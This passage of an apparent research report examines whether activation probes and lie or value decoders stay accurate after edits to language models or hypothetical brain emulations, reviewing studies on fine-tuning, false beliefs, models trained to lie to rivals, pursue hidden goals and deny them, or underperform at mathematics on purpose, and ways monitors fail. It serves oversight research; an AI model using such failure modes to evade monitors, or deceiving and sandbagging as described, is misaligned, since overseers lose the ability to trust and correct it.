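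The successful decoder may also have learned signs of prolonged or stronger stimulation as well as signs of recovery, because the five training patients' recovered weeks came later and often followed increases in voltage. The researchers recorded with the stimulation temporarily off, which removes direct electrical interference but not longer-lasting effects on the tissue. After a voltage increase, the score typically moved towards "recovered" within a week, while the clinical scale showed no consistent change. Alagapan and colleagues interpret this as progress in the brain that the symptoms had yet to reflect, but it could equally be an effect of the voltage on the score. In the sixth patient, who relapsed, the score rose months into the treatment. This is evidence against the score measuring only time, but it doesn't settle whether voltage affects the score.

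An emulation's operator would face a similar problem if every labelled example of the changed mind came from after the edit, because the decoder might learn to detect the edit.

Alagapan and colleagues had other evidence to check the score against. In another patient, the score indicated recovery well before the clinical scale did. The scale's individual items showed that anxiety had risen while the core symptoms of depression had not, and the psychiatrist's notes were consistent with this. People being treated for depression usually want their doctors to know how they feel, but someone hiding a change in values would offer much less help.

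### What an edit could do that learning can't

When the original cursor decoder was restored, the monkeys adjusted their activity until it worked again. If an emulated brain's plasticity were still on after an edit, its parts might similarly adjust to one another, so normal behaviour some weeks later wouldn't show that a lie decoder still worked.

An edit also need not stay within the limits that protected decoders in these experiments. Within a day, monkeys mostly reused activity patterns their circuits could already produce. An operator who rewired those circuits could immediately create new patterns, including ones that no amount of practice would produce. Changing global gain would also affect far more neurons at once than learning did in Paz and Vaadia's monkeys.

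Biological learning is also gradual enough for researchers to recalibrate along the way, as they did every day with T18. An operator could imitate this with some edits, for instance by changing a set of synapses a tenth of the planned amount at a time and refitting the decoder after each step. Small steps would make it easier to see when the decoder began to fail. But every refit would need new labels from the person being edited, and the edit might be changing their willingness to supply them.

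## Do probes still work on language models after their weights are changed?

Researchers can save a language model, change its weights, and run the same text through both versions, which nobody can do with a brain. The model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights, the numbers set in training, to turn the values it receives into new ones. The values for a particular text are its activations, which correspond to the firing rates in the earlier examples.

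Comparing a language model before and after an edit avoids many of the problems with the animal experiments, where neural activity can drift, electrodes can slip, and animals can tire or change how they run through a maze. An unedited model gives practically the same activations for the same text a year later, so if a probe's accuracy on the same texts falls after an edit, the edit is the cause.

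The comparison with a brain is weaker in other ways. Nothing in a language model adjusts to an edit the way plastic synapses would. The model's layers also read from and add to a shared running total, the residual stream, which may keep the directions they use stable through further training. It isn't clear that a brain has anything similar. Fixed decoders might therefore do worse on an edited emulation than on an edited language model.

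### Rounding and retraining

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested fixed probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes covered four questions: whether a request was harmful, whether a situation was high-stakes, whether a text contained personal information, and whether an alarming request was really unsafe. Each probe was a logistic regression on the prompt's last-token activations at one of six layers. Duan trained five versions of every probe on different subsets of the examples.

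Duan then changed the models' weights in 12 ways. Five were forms of rounding, such as storing each weight with 4 bits instead of 16. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to add to them. Duan trained one correction for following instructions in general, one for refusing unsafe requests, and one for removing personal information from text. Duan tested each one both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The last change was a safety correction trained on top of a model already rounded to 4 bits.

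Some rounded versions of Gemma weren't available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, probe, change, layer and training subset. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and called a probe unusable if its AUC ended up below 0.70.

| Change to the weights | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding, two general methods | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Rounding, weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
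| Rounding, weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, correction kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning, correction merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning a rounded model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Rounding did almost no harm, while fine-tuning caused a big drop about half the time. This fits the earlier argument that rounding errors largely cancel in a weighted sum and the effects of training don't. But these rounding methods were also designed to preserve the models' outputs, and Duan thinks this is why the probes survived. If an operator rounded an emulation's parameters more crudely, decoders trained on the original might stop working.

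Keeping a correction separate is mathematically equivalent to merging it, so those two rows should give the same results, and almost exactly the same probes failed in both. Three safety corrections trained independently also caused similar losses, so one bad training run is unlikely to explain the result. The last row is harder to interpret because it covers only safety training, whereas the two rows above it average over three kinds. The subject of the training may explain some of the extra damage.

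### Some probes were much more fragile than others

The personal-information probe had a big drop in 57.1 per cent of cases, the harmful-request probe in 35.9 per cent, the high-stakes probe in 21 per cent, and the unsafe-request probe in 7.9 per cent.

This sevenfold spread is partly an effect of the AUC scale. Turning round the earlier formula for AUC gives the separation between the two classes:

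SNR = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

The unsafe-request probe started with a median AUC of 0.993 and would have to lose about 35 per cent of its separation for the AUC to fall by 0.05. The personal-information probe started at 0.848 and would have to lose only 19 per cent. Converted in the same way, the median losses were about 8 per cent of separation for the unsafe-request probe and 32 per cent for the personal-information probe. These figures are rough because they assume bell curves and treat medians as if they came from a single probe. The personal-information probe still lost more, but by this measure its loss was about four times as large.

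Duan offers two reasons why the personal-information probe was so fragile. First, fine details of a text may lie along directions in which activations vary little, and training might easily disturb those directions. Second, two of the seven fine-tuned versions had been trained to handle personal information differently. The second reason looks doubtful, because in a later test this probe's AUC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, only one of which was privacy training.

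A small fall in AUC can also mean many more missed detections. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless requests, the harmful-request probe's detection rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. That median includes the rounded models, where hardly anything changed.

Duan calls the most stable probe a "refusal-compliance" monitor and takes its stability as a sign that retraining a behaviour needn't disable the probe for it. But the probe's labels come from XSTest, a set of test questions whose creators marked each one as safe or unsafe, so they don't record whether the model refused. The probe could therefore stay accurate in a model that had stopped refusing anything. The same is true of the other three probes, since all four detect properties of the input.

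### Predicting failures and repairing them

The signal was usually still present but had moved. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases, and these probes recovered a median of 98.1 per cent of the lost AUC.

Refitting takes labels, so it would help to know which probes need it. Duan tried to predict the losses from facts available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer, and how far apart the two classes were in the original activations. Duan fitted a statistical model to the results for some updates and used it to rank the likely losses for others. When a whole family of updates was held back from the fitting, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. When only 30 per cent of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them by this ranking found up to 38 percentage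 points more of the big drops than simpler methods did.

The method did less well when Duan held out one of the two language models, with a correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.64 for the table. An operator of the first human emulation would be even worse off, because there would be no comparable results to learn from.

Duan also repaired probes without any labels. The first step was to run a set of unlabelled texts through the original and updated models. This gave pairs of activation vectors, and Duan fitted a matrix **A** that carried each new vector as close as possible to its old partner. The original probe could then score the translated activity:

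*s* = **w**·(**Ax′**) + *b*

Here **x′** is the updated model's activation for a new text. Duan tried this in 216 cases. In 105, the probe hadn't lost enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The test for repair was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half its lost AUC or returned above 0.70, but recovery was often almost complete. The personal-information probe started at 0.855 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the flexibility of the fitting can't explain the repairs.

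Realignment worked far less well for T5's cursor decoder because nobody could record the same moment in both states of his brain. With paired recordings, each point in one state would have a known match in the other, so the rotated circle of eight directions would no longer look like a perfect fit.

An operator who saved an emulation before editing it could also collect pairs by asking both copies the same questions. But as with the other kinds of realignment, the map could hide a real change in what the person values.

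### Heavier training, smaller losses

Tsatsos studied much larger changes and found much smaller losses. The study started with four base models, which are trained only to continue text. Each had two successors. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek made by distillation, training the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 model.

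The probe distinguished safe from unsafe requests in XSTest, the question set Duan used for the most stable probe. XSTest uses the same alarming words in both classes. For example, it includes questions about killing a Python process and about killing a person. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of question it hadn't seen in training. On the eight successors, its AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on requests from a second collection, OR-Bench.

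Yet the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. In the four distilled models, the direction had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, and AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. In two chat models, it had rotated by only 17 degrees, and AUC rose by 0.027 and 0.006.

Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating questions that begin with "How" from the rest. Most of them rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the training had evidently changed the activations in general rather than just the safety direction.

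The earlier cosine formula predicts that, if rotation were the only problem, the probes would keep 82 to 86 per cent of the separation available in the distilled models. They kept 88 to 98 per cent, perhaps because part of the rotation lay in the probes' null space.

A fixed probe can still miss part of the signal when its AUC holds steady or rises, though. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the fixed probe's AUC rose from 0.899 to 0.926, but a refit probe reached 0.951. Training had strengthened the signal, and the fixed probe captured only about half of the improvement.

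These probes relied partly on the wording of the requests. On OR-Bench, a classifier given only the letters in each request had an AUC of 0.640, while the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 on the base models. A model that can still process English has to represent alarming words somehow, so a probe that relies on them should still work after most edits.

Some training changes a model very little. Tsatsos excluded models trained only by reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts at a task, because the available ones barely differed from their base models. In a preliminary run, their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002.

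### Why the two studies disagree

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | Two chat models | Four base models |
| Changes | Rounding and small trained corrections | Full training into chat and reasoning models |
| What the probes read | Four properties | Unsafe requests |
| Layers | Six fixed layers | The layer that worked best on the base model |
| Activations | Last token, in chat format | Average of the last eight tokens, in plain text |

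Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare the probes trained on XSTest. Duan's unsafe-request probe had a big drop in 50 of 630 cases. Even if fine-tuning caused all 50 drops, they would make up only 12 per cent of the 420 fine-tuned cases. At that rate, it isn't surprising that Tsatsos found no such drop in eight successors.

The choice of property can't explain everything. Duan's harmful-request probe did much worse than the unsafe-request one, although it read a property similar to the one Tsatsos's probe read on OR-Bench. The choice of layer probably matters little. Tsatsos tried a simpler decoder at every layer of every model, and its AUC never fell by more than 0.03.

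The kind of training seems more important. When developers turn a base model into a chat model, they teach it to refuse some requests, which may well sharpen its distinction between safe and unsafe requests. A sharper distinction would help offset any rotation. Duan's models had already been through that stage, so further training had less to add, but it could still move the signal away from the probe.

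Which tokens a probe reads may also matter. In chat format, the last token usually belongs to the formatting just before the reply, where training on conversations could be expected to have a strong effect. Averaging over eight tokens would dilute that effect. In 12 cases where Duan compared probes that read the model's reply with probes that read the prompt, the reply probes lost 0.082 of AUC and the prompt probes lost 0.030. But neither study varied the number of tokens while holding everything else constant.

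An emulation's operator would have to make similar choices about which neurons to read and when. A lie decoder that read activity just before the person spoke might lose accuracy faster than one that averaged over the whole conversation, even if the two were equally accurate at first.

### A direction that moved once and then settled

A third study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), followed one direction through successive stages of training. It examined how models represent the difference between being tested and being used. The researchers used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. To find the direction, the researchers subtracted the average activation for one kind of prompt from the average for the other.

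For two sizes of the model OLMo 3, they repeated this on the base model and after each of three later training stages. The directions from the later stages had cosine similarities with the base model's direction of about 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. The later directions had similarities of at least 0.998 with each other, or angles below 4 degrees. So most of the change happened in the first of the three stages, when the developers trained the models on examples of good responses, and the other two stages added little.

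This is only thin evidence that a probe fitted after the first major change would keep working from then on. Heidari and colleagues recalculated the direction at each stage, so the angles don't show how well an old probe would have worked. They also compared activations without rescaling them, and Tsatsos warns that a few numbers in the residual stream are far larger than the rest and can dominate such a comparison. In one of Tsatsos's model families, the unscaled similarity ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which examples were used. Duan's chat models had presumably settled too, but fine-tuning still disrupted many of their probes.

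It is doubtful that this direction measures whether a model thinks it is being tested, which would be a property of the mind. On individual prompts, the direction's score had a correlation of less than 0.19 with whether the model's output mentioned being tested, and for most of the six models studied, a random direction did as well or better. The direction may largely reflect what test questions look like.

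### Giving a model false beliefs

A truth probe comes closer to reading a mind, because a model can believe something false. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed and then applied a truth probe they had fitted before the change.

They trained the models on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, about an AI assistant from a fictitious company called Nexus Research. The documents gave the assistant one of four quirks, for example a strong concern for animal welfare. The researchers made the edit in two ways. One was to train the finished chat model directly on the documents. The other, which they call grafting, was to train the base model instead and add the resulting change in weights to the chat model:

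grafted model = chat model + (trained base model − base model)

Both methods led the models to treat Nexus Research as real. They also made the models more likely to classify other fictional things as real, even ones the documents never mentioned. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B whether various people, places and companies were real, and calculated the probability it gave to "real". For newly invented names, this averaged about 6 per cent before the edit, 23 per cent after grafting, and 60 per cent after direct training. For Harry Potter, it rose from 1 per cent to 25 per cent after grafting and 55 per cent after direct training.

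Nutter and colleagues fitted the truth probe on the unedited model, using 1,600 simple statements, half of them true, about cities, translations, the sizes of numbers and general facts. When they trained it on three of these subjects and tested it on the fourth, its AUC on Qwen averaged 0.947.

On simple statements of this kind, the fixed probe still worked almost perfectly in the edited models, with an average AUC of about 0.98 after direct training and 0.99 after grafting. On statements about whether things exist, its AUC fell from 0.84 in the unedited model to 0.65 after direct training and 0.75 after grafting. An operator who checked the probe only on simple statements would have missed this drop.

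### Did the truth probe fail?

The fall in AUC from 0.84 to 0.65 could be a sign that the probe still worked, because the labels were based on real-world facts. Harry Potter was labelled fictional, but the edited model had become much less confident that he is. If the probe tracks the model's beliefs, its score for Harry Potter should have risen, which would lower the AUC.

The details fit this explanation only partly. After direct training, the probe's average probability for made-up things rose only from 45 to 50 per cent, while for real things it fell from 76 to 60 per cent. In the model's own answers, by contrast, the probability for real things stayed at about 91 per cent and the probability for made-up things rose sharply.

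The edit may also have lowered all the probe's scores. If such a shift explains the whole 16-point fall for real things, correcting for it brings the rise for made-up things to 21 points, still well short of the 54-point change in the model's answers. The probe may be measuring something related to belief but distinct from it, such as how familiar a statement seems. Or the model's answers may exaggerate the change. When the researchers let the model reply freely and had a second model classify the replies, the first model accepted fewer fictional characters as real, but just as many made-up names.

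In a later stage of training, the researchers trained the models to conceal their quirks. One version of this training cut Qwen's belief in Nexus Research and its assistant from about 94 to 34 per cent. The probe's AUC on statements about existence then rose to 0.91, higher than in the unedited model, but the model's answers still separated real things from made-up ones less sharply than before the first edit. So the probe's AUC and the model's answers moved in the same direction at each step, but by different amounts.

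The result was different for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Direct training reduced the gap between the probe's average scores for real and made-up things from 28.6 percentage points to 11.1, but its AUC for telling real things from all the unreal ones barely fell, from 0.84 to 0.82. The scores moved closer together but stayed in much the same order, so a threshold set before training would be less reliable afterward.

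When a probe reads a property of the input, an experimenter can settle such questions by checking the input. Here the experimenter would need to know what the model really believes, and the only evidence of that is the model's answers and the probe itself.

Grafting disturbed the probe less than direct training did, which suggests that the way an operator makes an edit can matter as well as its purpose. For an emulation, grafting would mean training an earlier saved copy and adding the changes to the current one. But grafting may have disturbed the probe less partly because it sometimes changed behaviour less. On a 100-point scale of how strongly Llama showed its quirk, the unedited model scored 27, the grafted one 43 and the directly trained one 75.

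### Changes of character

The same edits affected the models' preferences. Nutter and colleagues had each model choose between two items at a time from a set of 500, and fitted a statistical model to its choices. Before the edit, Qwen chose its favoured item in an average pair with a probability of about 83 per cent. This fell to 67 per cent after direct training and 72 per cent after grafting, so training meant to install one quirk had made Qwen's preferences less definite in general.

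A decoder of values would be hard to fit or test on a mind like that, because an experimenter has to label each example with what the person prefers. If the person picks the same option only two times out of three, either label will often be wrong, and a falling AUC could mean that the decoder has failed or that the preference is weaker.

The researchers also tried to change a model's character more broadly. Earlier work had found that a model trained on bad medical or financial advice often becomes harmful on unrelated subjects. In Qwen3-14B, direct training on such advice led to misaligned answers to 15 to 17 per cent of harmless general questions. Grafting the same training onto the model produced almost no such answers, even though the trained correction was slightly larger in the financial case. Similar behaviour appeared only after the researchers multiplied the correction by 2.5 to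 3.

Another language model graded the answers, so this isn't a test of a fixed decoder. But the result extends the earlier point about the size of an edit. Two corrections of similar size, trained on the same examples, had very different effects on the model's character, and an operator who looked only at the weights could not have told which was which.

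## Could an edit cut the link between the decoded signal and lying or valuing?

After an edit, a decoder may measure the same signal as accurately as before, even though that signal is no longer closely related to lying. Suppose a decoder trained on ordinary liars actually measures nervousness. If an edit lets someone lie calmly, the decoder will give every lie a low score, which accurately reflects how little nervousness the person has.

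An edit could also change what the mind does with a signal. Someone who had stopped disapproving of harm could presumably still recognise it. A decoder that detected this recognition would stay accurate, but it would badly mislead anyone who used it to predict how the person would act.

Unlike in a rotation or a shift, the signal hasn't moved in either case, so mapping the new activity back to the old wouldn't help.

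### What brain scans of liars pick up

Attempts to detect lies with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, often rely on something that accompanies lying. According to *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, researchers usually assume that the truth is the natural answer, so a liar has to suppress it, and that the scanner can pick up the resulting conflict. In many of the experiments, researchers also told participants to lie, and *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* points out that people lying on instruction never have to choose between being truthful and gaining something by lying.

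Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, gave 33 people a reason to lie and let them choose whether to do so. Each participant saw two ways of dividing money with a partner, such as $10 for the participant and $7 for the partner, or the reverse. The participant then sent a message to the partner, who chose between the options without seeing the amounts. In the deception game, the participant told the partner which option would earn the partner more, and had to lie to steer the partner towards the option that paid the participant more. In the control game, the participant wrote only "I prefer that you choose option A" (or B), which makes no claim about the amounts.

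The researchers trained a decoder on scans from the deception game and tested it on people who were not in the training data. Given the average scan of a person's lies and the average scan of their honest messages, it told the two apart for 26 of the 33 people (78.8 per cent). On single messages, its AUC was only 0.566. If the scores followed bell curves, a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of honest messages would catch about 2 per cent of lies.

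They then used the same decoder on the control game, where nobody was lying. It identified the selfish choices in 69.7 per cent of cases, with an AUC of 0.554 on single messages. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference between the two games. But the decoder also performed at chance in distinguishing lies from selfish choices that involved no lie, which is stronger evidence against using it as a lie detector. An edit that made someone more selfish but no less honest might well trigger it.

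Lee and colleagues also found a partial remedy by training a new decoder to detect lies while forcing it to perform at chance on the control game. This removed all the apparent signal from the primary visual cortex, but some remained in other areas, including parts of the anterior cingulate and superior frontal cortex. The new decoder could also tell lies from merely selfish choices.

This method can only remove processes that accompany lying if they also occur in the control game. The effort of composing a falsehood, or unease about it, would occur only in the deception game and could remain in the "deception-specific" signal. Participants may well have felt such unease, because they recommended the selfish option less often when that meant lying (54.6 per cent of messages) than when it didn't (61.9 per cent).

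### Two labels that always agree

Researchers can construct the problem exactly in language models. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Jayabahu describes a game in which a prompt gives a model a secret digit, 0 or 1, and someone then asks for it. The model should give the true digit to an ally and the other digit to a rival.

Suppose researchers train a probe to read the true digit, using only conversations with allies. In every example, the true digit is also the answer the game calls for. Nothing in the labels can decide which of the two the probe has learned to read, however many examples there are. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the two always differ, so the same scores must satisfy

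AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

A probe that follows the prescribed answer will therefore rank the true digits in reverse order whenever the model is supposed to lie.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low AUC doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

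The reversal doesn't always happen. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the digit was, and probes trained on allies had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. So knowing that the labels agree is not enough to predict how the probe will behave later, and neither is testing it on more honest answers. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes made no mistakes on held-out conversations with allies, but the one that Jayabahu had refitted under the prompt then in use had an AUC of 0.080 with rivals, while the other had 0.986.

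The experiment provides limited evidence. The prompt states the digit, so the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. That probe also had about twice as many training examples as the other. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the digit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation still reached 1.000 in the deeper layers of one model. However, that model was lying on instruction, because training by reward never produced a model that lied selectively in the harder version.

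If operators could collect only cooperative, truthful answers before an edit, a truth decoder trained on them would have the same ambiguity, because it could be tracking either truth or the expected answer. The two might first differ when the edited person began to deceive, which is when the operators would most need to know which one the decoder tracked.

### Lying, or being told to lie

A decoder fitted partly on instructed lies, like the one described at the start of the report, avoids that particular ambiguity but has another, because the instruction and the lie always come together. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the label "told to lie" agrees with the label "lied" when the two instructions are equally common:

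agreement = ½[(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₗ]

Here *d*ₕ is the share of false answers under the honest instruction and *d*ₗ is the share under the instruction to lie. If the subject always obeys, *d*ₕ is 0, *d*ₗ is 1 and the labels agree completely, so a disobedient subject is more informative.

Language models did not always lie when told to in Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026). Kumar asked four sizes of Gemma 3 factual questions, with a prompt that called for either honest or deliberately false answers. The probes separated examples labelled honest from those labelled deceptive with AUCs of at least 0.998. But in 29 to 41 per cent of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer anyway. If it never answered falsely under the honest prompt, labels based on the prompt agreed with labels based on whether the answer was false in only about 80 to 86 per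 cent of cases.

The probe hardly distinguished failed lies from successful ones. On the 4-billion-parameter model, its AUC was 0.998 when the model answered falsely and 0.999 when it answered correctly. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998. Kumar notes that the probe may be detecting an intention to deceive, or just the kind of prompt. The results don't show which. Some of the correct answers could be failed attempts to lie, since a model that is wrong about a fact can try to lie and tell the truth by accident.

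Kumar then tried the probes on other kinds of deception. The probe trained on instructed lies had an AUC of 0.147, far worse than guessing, at detecting when the largest model contradicted its own estimated belief on questions adapted from a benchmark called MASK. A probe trained on MASK had an AUC of 1.00 there but 0.402 on the instructed lies. Choosing a better layer didn't help. If "deception" covers several patterns of activity, an edit could shift a person from the kind the decoder was trained to detect to one it would miss.

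Other results are more favourable to probes. The probes also failed when the model answered in the style of a pirate or a poet, but the training examples were at fault. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the average AUC on four unfamiliar styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar also tested whether the probes were reading something like mental effort, measured by how uncertain the model was about its next word. Removing the part of the score that this uncertainty could explain lowered the AUC by at most 0.004. That rules out next-word uncertainty as the explanation for the probes' success in these models, although such uncertainty isn't much like the strain a person might feel when lying. In all these tests, the models lied because they were instructed to.

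### Evidence that probes can detect disbelief

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues. They tried to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false, and avoided the question of intent. They accept as evidence of a belief that the conversation clearly establishes the fact, that the model reliably asserts it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or that training required the model to learn it.

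Their training set has 163,016 conversations, nearly all of the first kind. Many begin with an honest or dishonest answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one, and the reverse holds for "no". The researchers included all four combinations so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "yes" or earlier dishonesty. This is the same remedy as training on both allies and rivals.

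In one test of the probes, researchers first established what a model believed by asking it a multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and keeping the question only if it gave the same answer every time. Then they added a hint that favoured a different answer and collected cases where the model changed its answer and cases where it didn't. The probes read the model's activity during a later reply about whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. If the model had changed its answer, "yes" would be false even if the hint had honestly changed its mind. On Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, the most elaborate probe had a near-perfect AUC.

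Another test used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two models could give the same denial, but only the one with the goal would be lying. In one such comparison, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995, which no one could have done from the text alone. Across eight models with hidden goals, the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

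This is good evidence that something in a model's activity can follow its beliefs, even after training that taught it to lie. But the researchers trained a new probe for each of the eight models, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe fitted before the hidden goal existed would have detected it. Refitting was easy because the labels came from facts stated in the conversations, and the same conversations could be used with any model. The probes also had little advantage over the model's own output probabilities. Comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying gave a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the main probe.

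Hollinsworth and colleagues think the probe may have been right even in the case where it scored worst. That model was trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, and they argue that, when asked, it may not have believed it had this goal. The probe's AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. That fits their explanation, but the example also gave the model direct evidence of what it had done. As with the truth probe that Nutter and colleagues tested, it is hard to tell a decoder's mistake from a belief the researchers didn't expect.

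People can also deceive others with true statements. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, some participants deceived a partner by sending a true message that they expected the partner to disbelieve. The study concludes that brain activity can reveal this intention. But a decoder of disbelief should give the message a low score, because the sender believes it. If an edit made someone better at misleading people with true statements, the decoder could still detect disbelief perfectly while catching less of their deception.

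### An edit that removes the discomfort of lying

Many people dislike lying even when nobody would find out, and *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty* lists this aversion as part of what keeps people honest. Suppose an operator removes the aversion, perhaps to help someone whose guilt over trivial lies has become disabling. The person still knows which statements are false and can still choose whether to make them.

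In the earlier worked example, lies scored on average 3 points higher than honest answers. Suppose discomfort contributed 2 of those points and the person's awareness that the statement was false contributed 1. If the edit removes the discomfort, the gap shrinks to 1 point. The AUC falls from 0.983 to 0.76, and the decoder detects 9 per cent of lies, down from 75 per cent.

The edit would probably also make lying more common. Suppose it raises the number of lies in 10,000 statements from 10 to 100. Before the edit, the decoder raises about 107 alarms, 7 or 8 of them for actual lies. Afterwards it raises about 108, 9 of them for actual lies. The operator sees almost the same number of alarms, but the number of missed lies has risen from 2 or 3 to 91.

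The amount of damage depends on how the operators obtained their original examples. Someone who lies on instruction has permission and may feel no discomfort, so a decoder trained on such lies might survive this edit fairly well. An edit that made lying effortless would be more likely to damage it. Lies that people chose to tell would be closer to real life, but a decoder trained on them might rely heavily on discomfort.

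Operators could check for this weakness before the edit by testing the decoder on bluffs in a card game, which are false but usually comfortable, and on embarrassing admissions, which are true but uncomfortable. If it missed the bluffs and flagged the admissions, they could retrain it with both sets included, much as Lee and colleagues used their control game. But they would have to think of discomfort in advance, and an edit might separate lying from something else that usually accompanies it and that nobody had thought to test.

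### When the mind stops using the signal

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared what probes could decode from language models with the answers the models gave. The study covered six base models and their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. The tasks included judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true.

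Probes could decode authorship from the models' activity, with a median AUC of about 0.83 for short chat messages, 0.97 for newspaper articles and over 0.99 for summaries of textbooks. But the models' own answers were often near chance or below it, and in 14 of 18 comparisons they were worse after post-training. Gemma 3 12B's AUC on the textbook summaries, for example, fell from 0.88 to 0.68.

These figures measure how far each model leaned towards "AI" for different texts. In many cases the model gave the same final answer for nearly all the texts, so the change would have been hard to see from its answers alone.

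With negated statements, post-training had the opposite effect. Probes could decode the truth perfectly from the base version of the Apertus model, but the model's own answers had an AUC of about 0.27, as if it were ignoring the word "not". After post-training, its answers were almost perfect too. The probes fitted to each version had the same AUC, so their scores didn't show that the model had gone from mostly wrong to right.

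To find where the change had happened, Laubrock copied activations from one version of a model into the other. The base version of Apertus had an AUC of 0.62 on the textbook summaries. Laubrock replaced its activations halfway through the network with those from the further-trained version. Replacing the activations for the text made no difference, but replacing those for the question that followed lowered the AUC to 0.38. At that depth, the further training had mainly affected how the model used the text when processing the question.

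Authorship probes that read activity on the text itself worked almost equally well across versions. Probes that read activity just before the model answered lost much more performance when moved between versions, especially in the later layers. A decoder may therefore be stable because it reads activity far from the decision, which may also mean it reveals little about a change in conduct. A decoder that reads activity closer to the decision might track conduct better but need refitting more often.

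Training sometimes changes both what information a model has and how it uses it. In OLMo 2, another of the models, copying the activations for a negated statement into the base version transferred up to 82 per cent of the improvement, so training had also changed how the model represented the statement. After post-training, even newly fitted authorship probes did worse at the answering point on at least one set of texts in four of the six model families.

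A little training was enough to change how a model used the information. Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labelled judgments about who had written news articles. The model's AUC on separate newspaper articles was about 0.94, compared with 0.48 when the added labels were random. But on chat messages it fell to about 0.34, apparently because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat. An operator who tested the edited model only on news would have thought the edit had worked.

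Authorship and truth are both properties of the input here, and the models had nothing at stake when they gave opinions about the texts. Still, the same could happen with values. Suppose a decoder of "disapproval of harm" really detects that a person has recognised a request as harmful. It flags 98 of 100 harmful requests and 2 of 100 harmless ones. Before an edit, the person refuses 95 of the 100 flagged requests. After the edit weakens their concern for others, they refuse only 40. If their recognition of harm hasn't changed, the decoder still flags the same 100 requests. It therefore still classifies requests with 98 per cent accuracy, but it no longer reliably predicts whether the person will refuse them.

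### A gap between a probe and an answer can mislead too

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a similar separation during reinforcement learning. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting words, and then asked for the task paired with one of the names. While a version of OLMo 3 was being trained to write computer code, its share of correct answers with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps. A probe refitted at each step showed no trend.

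They caution that the lack of a trend doesn't prove the information stayed constant. In another measurement during training on code, a refitted probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.792, while a fixed probe's fell further, to 0.714. This experiment therefore doesn't establish that training affected only how the model used the information.

They also show that a probe can be right on every one of a model's errors even though the information has reached the model's output. Suppose a model scores two answers, A and B, and chooses the one with the higher score. It always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always chooses A, but anyone could work out the right answer from B's score. The information changes B's score but never changes the choice. Disapproval might likewise make a person hesitate without stopping them.

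### Testing the link to conduct

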